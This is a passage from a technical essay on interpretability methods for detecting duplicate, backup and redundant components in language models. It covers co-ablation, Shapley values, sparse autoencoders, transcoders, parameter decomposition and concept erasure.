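Their other correction deals with cancellation. If a component's direct effect is 1 and later components offset 0.95 of it, the total effect is 0.05. If AtP overestimates the offsetting part by 5%, its estimate of the total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which makes a large effect less likely to disappear. They call this step GradDrop, and they call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

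AtP\* is a good way to decide which components to examine first, but it approximates the effect of replacing one component in an otherwise intact network. If A has a perfect duplicate, the true effect is zero, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't help.

Kramár and colleagues also suggest replacing random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low, to bound the size of any effects it might have missed. This could also reveal some redundancy, because a random half of those components will include both members of a duplicate pair about one time in four, and replacing both together should do visible damage.

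### Removing two components together

If we suspect component B duplicates A, we can calculate I(A,B) from four runs of the network: intact, without A, without B, and without either. The result depends on what we measure. For example, suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit margin between the only two plausible answers, and the rest of the network adds nothing.

| State | Logit margin | Probability of the right answer |
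|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 0.998 |
| Without either one of the heads | 3 | 0.953 |
| Without both | 0 | 0.500 |

The interaction in the margin is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the heads contribute independently, but the interaction in the probability is about +0.41, which makes them look redundant. Both results are correct, because another head adds little probability when the network is already nearly certain. We should measure the margin to find out whether one head's output makes the other's unnecessary before the softmax.

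Even when we use the margin, a positive interaction doesn't prove that B can do A's job, because B may be a brake.

Interactions between components also distort experiments on single components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect researchers attribute to a patched component includes terms that depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, components whose importance depends on others can therefore look irrelevant or more important than they are. The paper also shows that two possible remedies, changing the estimator and changing the unit of analysis, fail in predictable ways.

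Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, so it would help to test some and predict the rest. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tried this in an artificial system with a known structure. The system disabled its own components, singly and in pairs, and learned to predict the effects of interventions it hadn't yet tried. Increasing the number of pairs tested from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method identified redundant pairs but didn't reliably identify pairs whose members work better together than separately. This is encouraging for the search for duplicates, though a language model has many more components and we can't check the predictions against a known structure.

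### Conditional co-ablation

Often we know what A does and want to find out which other components could replace it. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for components that matter more once A is gone. It requires a primary set, which contains one or more components that we already believe perform the function. The procedure is:

1. Ablate each of the other components separately in the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
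2. Ablate the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still missing, ablate each of the other components again and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the components by the difference.

To measure the size of a change, Gong and colleagues use all the logits. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact network, and v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by these probabilities, the size is

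Σpᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is the same for every logit, since it wouldn't affect the probabilities.

Unlike the interaction alone, the score can distinguish a backup from a brake because it compares sizes. It is positive for a backup, whose removal changes the output more once A is gone, and negative for a brake, whose removal then changes the output less.

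Gong and colleagues' proof that a dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact network rests on a simple construction. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let b be the activation of a possible backup. The network's support for the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b

An irrelevant component n has an activation of 1, the same as the backup b, but doesn't appear in the formula. While q is 1, the support is 1 whatever the value of b. b and n therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score calculated from these three measurements can distinguish them. When q becomes 0, the support equals b, so ablating b reduces the support from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

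### How well co-ablation finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2's indirect object circuit, with the three name movers as the primary set. They ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight known backups ranked. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
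|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| AtP\* (with GradDrop) in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states seems to matter more than how we measure effects. When Gong and colleagues calculated AtP\* scores before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, the AUC rose to 0.938.

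The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. Six of the eight known backups were in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be undocumented backups. AtP\* in the intact network ranked none of the known backups in its top eight.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing other heads would make the backups stand out. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth in the network, damage when removed, and how far removal shifted the output. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The result therefore depends on which heads we remove, and the amount of disruption alone can't explain it.

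Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which might favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled another list, without removing anything, of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact network. On these heads, co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

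The indirect object circuit is still the only case in which the method could be checked against documented backups. A test on eight other models removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads chosen by various methods. Averaged across model families, removing the ten heads chosen by co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing ten random heads, compared with 6.9 times for AtP\*. Co-ablation's clear advantage over AtP\* didn't carry over to this test, but the test measures only damage, not whether the chosen heads are backups.

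Co-ablation also needs at least one primary component to start from. One of the three name movers was enough to find the backups with an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced the AUC to 0.74. The hardest case is an OR gate with both inputs active, because it has no obvious primary component. We might still find one by measuring direct effects, as researchers did with the name movers, or by restoring activations in a corrupted run.

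### Shapley values

Shapley values don't require us to choose a primary set. We start with every component removed, restore them one at a time, and note how much each one improves the performance when it returns. A component's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. In the notation of Zavaglia and colleagues, if v(S) is the performance with only the components in S intact, the value for component i is

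γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ[v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n components, and Sᵢ contains the components that come before i.

In an OR gate with inputs A and B, whichever input we restore first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. In an AND gate, the first input we restore adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1, so both values are again ½.

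A Shapley value alone therefore can't distinguish duplicates from components that only work together. With two inputs, A's Shapley value is the average of the effect of corrupting A in a clean run and the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run. These effects are 0 and 1 for the OR gate, and 1 and 0 for the AND gate, so the average is the same for both. Averaging discards the difference between the two effects, which is the interaction. Shapley values are still useful for finding duplicates, because they give each duplicate a nonzero value where single ablations would give it zero.

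Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single ablations with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. They used an evolutionary algorithm to develop the network's connections rather than training a fixed design. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings.

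Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. In single ablations, removing it with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect on the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this to competition between possible actions. An input neuron labeled −4 excites neuron 0, which also has an inhibitory connection to itself. Cutting only the inhibitory connection makes neuron 0 so active that the network keeps choosing to do nothing. The network plays normally again if the input from −4 is also cut. This resembles the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly restores an animal's vision.

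In a simplified version, let the performance be 1 if the network plays and 0 if it freezes.

| Inhibitory loop | Input from −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Cut | Present | 0 |
| Present | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

The loop's Shapley value is ½ and the input's is −½. Their interaction, as defined above, is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as for the two inputs to an AND gate. (Fakhar and Hilgetag define interaction with the opposite sign, so they call this pair's interaction positive, or "net-synergy".) But the loop and the input don't work together to produce anything, since the loop is needed only because the input is there. To tell this arrangement from an AND gate, we also need the single effects, which show that cutting the input alone does no harm.

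The estimated values for the full network agree with this picture. The loop has a high positive value and the input has a large negative one. Neuron 0 also had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, which Fakhar and Hilgetag take as evidence that single ablations had missed the most important one. Whether that follows depends on what "important" means. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network hardly changes the score, so its high value must come from networks in which other neurons are missing too. Testing those networks can reveal hidden dependencies, but it may not show what the neuron contributes during normal play.

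### Searching for a replacement circuit

We can also remove a whole circuit and search the rest of the network for another one. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 small and three newer models with three to four billion parameters. They studied how the models tell whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" is likely to continue with a word such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word such as "storm". They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things.

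They found circuits by ranking connections using gradients averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean activations, a method related to AtP. In each model, they then kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

Cutting only the 20 highest-ranked connections left 1–6% of the difference. None of the other sets of 20 that they tried did nearly as much damage, and the most harmful of these still left 58%. Punzo and colleagues then searched again among the remaining connections:

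| Model | Left after cutting the top 20 connections | Best new circuit without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the whole original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0.007% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

The new circuits fell far short of the 85% required of the original. But the first two columns are almost the same, so the new search added little to what the ablation had already shown. If a network can no longer do something after an ablation, we wouldn't expect to find a circuit for it in what remains. The main exception would be a working circuit whose effect is canceled by another component, as in the Sprague effect. The new search makes that less likely here.

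This is good evidence that the remaining connections can't take over the task under the conditions tested, but much weaker evidence that each component in the original circuit has no duplicate.

**The circuit may contain a bottleneck.** The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in these models. Suppose two later heads are exact duplicates and both depend on this MLP for information about the verb. Cutting the connection would disable both heads, so a search for a replacement would fail even though either head could have replaced the other.

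The original circuit may already contain the duplicates, in which case removing the circuit removes them too. The way Punzo and colleagues ranked connections makes this quite plausible. If we increase both inputs to an OR gate together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 until their sum reaches 1, and 0 after that. The average is ½, so a method that averages gradients along such a path can find both inputs where ordinary AtP would find neither. To test for duplicates within the circuit, we would have to remove one component at a time and check whether others, inside or outside the circuit, become more important.

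Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup that is spread over many connections, or one that would show up only with different sentences or another measure of success. How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to find a duplicate if there was one. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a component has a duplicate, and that the search never reports one that doesn't exist. If it finds a real duplicate with probability s, then after a failed search

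P(duplicate) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

| Chance of finding a real duplicate | P(duplicate) after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

We can estimate s by running the same search where we know that duplicates exist. We could remove the name movers from GPT-2 small and check whether the search finds the known backups, or plant duplicates ourselves by replacing a neuron with two copies that each have half its output weight. Planting copies this way doesn't change what the network computes, and we know which components the search should find. A search that finds planted copies may still miss degenerate components, which can be harder to recognise. But if it misses even exact copies, its failure to find a duplicate is very weak evidence that a component is unique.

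## How interpretability tools represent spread-out and repeated features

A search through single neurons and attention heads can miss duplicates of a feature that is spread over hundreds of neurons. Researchers therefore train a second system to divide the network into units that each stand for one feature, and study those units. The number of units that represent a feature depends on both the network and how the second system divides it.

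To compare the methods on a case with a known answer, suppose three neurons in a language model detect French text. Neurons A and B, both in layer 3, are exact duplicates. Neuron C, in layer 6, responds to the same words and adds the same vector to the residual stream. Each neuron adds the vector with strength 1, so the French signal has strength 2 after layer 3 and strength 3 after layer 6.

### Sparse autoencoders

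A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, or dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. If x is the vector of activations, then

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a list of numbers f, called latents, which is usually much longer than x. The function σ keeps the latents from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own fixed direction and adds up the results to reconstruct x. Training minimises

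‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too many latents. In the simplest SAEs, S(f) is the sum of the latents. The decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. A newer type, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest latents for each input and needs no penalty.

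An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 6 would probably have one French latent, with a value of 3. If we ablate neuron A, the latent falls to 2, but nothing in the dictionary shows that three neurons contribute to it. An SAE trained on the neurons of layer 3 would also merge A and B into one latent, because they are always active together. So a feature with only one latent may come from several duplicate neurons.

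Merging lets us remove the effect of all three neurons at once, without knowing where they are, by subtracting the latent's whole contribution from the residual stream. This tests whether later layers depend on the French signal, but not whether any one neuron is its only source.

### Splitting and absorption

SAEs can also have several latents for what we would count as one feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could describe every coloured shape with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

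When inputs combine three colours with three shapes, a sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours nine latents, one for each combination, over six latents for the individual colours and shapes. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "blue square" latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. If the dictionary is large enough, training may therefore replace the "blue" latent with three latents that each cover blue for one shape. Ablating the "blue square" latent then removes blue from squares but not from circles. The network's own representation of blue hasn't changed, but the network now appears to have three separate blue detectors.

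In feature splitting, a latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, another to digits, and the third to ordinary text encoded in base64.

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The direction of the "lion" latent can include the information that the word starts with L. The general latent then doesn't need to be active on "lion", so one fewer latent is active. The general latent looks like a detector for all words that start with L, but it doesn't activate on "lion".

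*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures both effects in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models. It trains probes to recognise a word's first letter from only a few latents. Adding a second latent hardly helped for the letter N but helped a lot for L, which suggests that the L feature had split in two. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents at a time.

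Absorption can look like redundancy in an ablation experiment. If the "lion" latent already carries the information that the word starts with L, the model can still spell "lion" after we ablate the latent for words starting with L. We might mistake this for a backup taking over. Whether the "lion" latent carries that information depends on the SAE rather than on the model.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found more extreme splitting in a related type of dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, although many latents promoted the word on some. Larger dictionaries tended to have narrower latents. To deal with this, they group similar latents by hand into "supernodes", so the number of units for a feature also depends on the researcher's judgement.

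### Dictionaries that disagree

If SAEs found the network's own set of features, SAEs of different sizes should broadly agree. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it worsens the reconstruction, the smaller SAE already contained the information and the sum now counts it twice.

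Of the 1,536 latents in one sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were especially poor where that phrase occurred. Finding only one latent for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network represents the feature only once, since a larger SAE might have a second.

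Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents can be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into scientists, famous people, German and a few others. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts leave out a lot of what makes each latent distinctive.

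SAEs of the same size also learn different sets of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared only 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

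More runs reduced the disagreement slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so we can't dismiss them all as noise.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares their main setting with two other types of SAE that use a similar number of latents at a time.

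| Type of SAE | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and studied a different model, which is probably why they found milder disagreement than Paulo and Belrose did. They also found that removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their being active less often.

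Unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another describes it with

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

The second three are also perpendicular and have length 1. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the usual threshold the two dictionaries have no matching directions, yet both span the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues found similar agreement in GPT-2, where the region that the unstable latents spanned in one run was a good approximation of the region they spanned in another, even though the individual latents didn't match.

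Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is right either. The ReLU SAEs in the table agreed with one another most but explained the least, and every run could split blue into the same three latents. Stability is still a useful check, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automated explanations of the latents could still score well.

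Calling an SAE latent "the only feature for X" means that no other latent represents X in one dictionary, which has a particular size and was trained from a particular seed at one point in the network. The claim is stronger if it also holds in other dictionaries, but it is still about a direction, not the components that write to it.

### One unit for several layers

If we train a separate SAE for each layer's residual stream, the French feature will appear again in every layer from 3 onwards. Shi and colleagues describe how Lindsey and others designed crosscoders to avoid this repetition. A crosscoder is an SAE in which each latent has a decoder direction for each of several layers. In the basic version, every latent reads from all those layers. In other versions, each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. On an 18-layer model, a basic crosscoder reached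 a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents.

In the French example, a crosscoder could describe the whole signal with one latent. The latent's decoder strength would be 0 before layer 3, 2 from layer 3 to layer 5, and 3 from layer 6 onwards. The increase at layer 6 shows that something there added to the signal. The crosscoder would not separate the contributions of A and B, because both arrive in layer 3.

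A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it models a computation rather than a set of activations. Separate transcoders for each layer would have two French latents in total, one for A and B together and one for C.

A cross-layer transcoder merges these as well. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the latents at layer ℓ read the residual stream x^ℓ, and the prediction for each MLP's output adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

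a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. One French latent at layer 3 can write to the predicted outputs of both layer 3 and layer 6. If we suppress this latent and its effects in both layers, we remove all three copies.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions how much transcoders add, since many of their latents are "neurons in disguise". It compares transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons of each MLP, in some versions with a learned correction. The transcoders distorted the model's predictions substantially more than any neuron-based version did. Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite, though they selected neurons by a threshold and used different models. If a latent is mostly one neuron, duplicates of the latent cause the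 same problems as duplicates of the neuron.

### Parallel paths in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer. They replace all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions to get a "replacement model" made of latents. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model built with their largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt, they add the remaining errors back as extra nodes so the output matches exactly. They also hold attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run.

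With these values fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum. The contribution of latent s to a later latent t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total strength of the direct connections between them. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the answer. Researchers then remove the nodes and arrows that matter least.

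The graphs often show several paths at once. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either group of latents greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as we would expect if the paths were separate.

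Separate paths aren't necessarily redundant. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes that the answer ends in 5 and another estimates that it is about 92. Neither path can produce 95 alone. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. If the two paths had been duplicates, ablating one would have left the answer at 95.

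Attribution graphs are less suited to finding backups. A dormant backup has an activation of zero, so all its arrows have zero strength and it doesn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues face this problem with latents that represent being unable to answer, which known names such as Michael Jordan suppress. They found these latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. We could look for backups similarly, by comparing which latents are active before and after an ablation.

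Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions. This prevents the kind of self-repair seen in the indirect object task, where the backup heads take over because their attention changes once the name movers are removed. The experiments can therefore show that a path contributes to an answer, but not that the model has no other way to produce it.

### Copies and chains

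Merging latents across layers can also hide a sequence of steps. Suppose that neuron C responds to the signal from A and B instead of directly to the French words. The strengths in the intact model are still 2 after layer 3 and 3 after layer 6, so a cross-layer transcoder could use the same latent for both arrangements. But ablating A and B leaves a strength of 1 if C is an independent copy that responds to the words, and nothing if C depends on A and B.

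Ameisen and colleagues give a real example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into latents in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it omits the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark latents that the separate transcoders showed.

The blog post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests the problem on a tiny network with a known mechanism. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it must decide whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

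e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the same goes for c, d, g and h. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network clearly works in two steps, because i depends on the four neurons before it.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to both sets of outputs. In the real network, cutting the link from the first layer to the second destroys the answer, but the transcoder suggests that it wouldn't.

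The post attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of a latent's decoder directions. A latent that writes equally strongly to nine layers has a combined length √9 = 3 times that of a latent writing to one. Nine separate latents would incur about nine times the penalty of one. These figures are approximate because the actual penalty levels off for large values. Training therefore favours latents that start early and write to many layers. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often used over three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders used similar numbers throughout. Penalising each layer separately should reduce the imbalance, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference.

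The two kinds of transcoder can support different conclusions about a language model. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With separate transcoders, general latents for lists of present-tense verbs appeared to contribute to the model's prediction of "sell". These latents were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent latents, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The true mechanism is unknown, according to the post. The two transcoders came from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

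The post recommends breaking the link between the layers in the original model to test whether they compute a feature separately or in dependent steps. If the later layer still produces the feature, it can do so without the earlier one. In a cross-layer transcoder, the only latent for X may stand for one computation, several copies of it, or several steps that depend on one another, and only an experiment on the original model can show which.

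### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, whereas the methods so far describe its activations or imitate its layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on each input. Their method required too much computation for anything but toy models, because every component was as large as the whole network.

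*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent of a matrix reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents from different matrices that tend to be active together can be grouped into larger components.

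This method treats duplicates in the same layer differently from duplicates in different layers. Neurons A and B have the same input weights, so a single piece can describe both, with a v that detects French and a u that points to both neurons. Neuron C's weights are in another matrix, so they need another piece.

C's piece may not be marked as important, even if C can produce the model's answer. Suppose that either the layer 3 pair or C is enough for that answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* requires that any combination of unimportant pieces be removable, so we can't mark both as unimportant, because removing both would change the answer. But if we mark the pair as important, we can safely remove C. Training rewards marking as few pieces as possible, so it would tend to mark only one of the two and hide the other. We might still find the hidden copy by looking for pieces that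 respond strongly to an input but are marked as unimportant there.

Requiring every combination to be removable also discourages splitting. If the method replaced one blue piece with several overlapping ones, those it marked as unimportant would still be partly switched on during training and distort the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When the number of available pieces rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given.

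In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the pieces in a small decomposition. This is weaker evidence, because pieces from separate decompositions don't resemble each other much, and a piece with no match counts as not having split.

The method can reveal functions that are spread over several attention heads. In the model's second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Query and key weights together determine where a head attends, and the decomposition isolated one piece of each that together produce this behaviour in several heads at once. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The heads share this rule for where to attend, but they aren't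 duplicates, because they move information from and to different parts of the residual stream.

Parameter decomposition doesn't give a unique list of mechanisms either. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each unit and its closest match in a run with a different random seed.

| Method | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoders for separate layers | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 |
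| Parameter decomposition, directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, directions written (u) | 0.48 |

The transcoders here were trained to match each layer's activations, as is usual. When they were trained to match the model's final output instead, as the decomposition is, their similarity fell to 0.44 and 0.35. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" rather than one correct set.

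The tests for unimportant pieces are also incomplete. When a 20-step search looked for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, the model's predictions changed moderately. With 320 steps, they changed drastically. Some of those pieces must matter when others are missing, as hidden duplicates would, though small effects from many unrelated pieces could also add up to a large change. If a decomposition marks only one piece as important for X, that piece was enough when the others were removed in the ways tested, but another piece might have been enough too.

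### Probes and concept erasure

A linear probe is a simpler tool. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w · x + b, and classifies a property as present if the result is positive. If the probe classifies new examples accurately, the property can be read along the direction w.

To find out whether w is the only such direction, we can remove it and try again. This is the idea behind iterative nullspace projection. With w scaled to length 1, each round replaces every activation vector x with

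x′ = x − (w · x)w

We then train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing. If this takes 20 rounds, the first direction was not the only one from which the property could be read.

However, the number of rounds can differ from the number of copies. Suppose that two neurons each carry a signal y, which is 1 for French and −1 for English, plus independent noise of equal strength. The best probe then weights the neurons equally. Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the neurons, in which the two signals cancel, so one round removes both copies.

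Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first neuron and 2 in the second. The best probe gives the cleaner neuron four times as much weight, so w points along (4, 1), while the signal itself lies along (1, 1). Removing w therefore leaves part of the signal behind. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the two languages are equally common, the best possible accuracy is:

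| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any removal | 87% |
| After one round | 65% |
| After two rounds | 50% |

Both cases have two copies, but one takes one round and the other takes two.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all the linear information in one step. It relies on the fact that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, on the usual measures of error, if the average activation vector is the same with and without the property. Let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and r the direction that reads the property best. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE replaces x with

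x′ = x − [r · (x − μ) / (r · δ)]δ

In the example, the method estimates the signal along r = (4, 1) and then removes that estimate along δ = (1, 1), the direction in which the signal lies. Accuracy falls from 87% to 50% in one step, and the method makes the smallest average change to the activations that achieves this.

LEACE always needs to subtract along only one direction to erase a yes-or-no property, whether one neuron carries it or a thousand do. Finding a single direction for French therefore doesn't tell us how many neurons detect it. In our first example, A, B and C all write along the same direction, and LEACE would erase all three contributions after layer 6.

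A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. For example, the network may pass on a detail of its input that has no bearing on its answer and that no later component reads.

Erasure comes closer to testing whether the network uses a property, because we can run the rest of the network on the altered activations. If its behaviour changes, the network may have been using the property or something correlated with it. Erasing French, for example, could also remove much of the information about accented letters. If its behaviour doesn't change, the network may not have needed the property, or a later layer may have recovered it from another position in the text or from a pattern that no linear probe can read. Erasing the property after every layer would block many of these routes but make it harder to tell which layer's copy had mattered.

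## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, such as the indirect object circuit in GPT-2. This assumes that no other set of components and connections would explain the behaviour equally well, which extends the uniqueness premise from a single component to a whole explanation. The assumption can be false even if the researcher has described every component in the circuit correctly.

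### Listing every explanation of a small network

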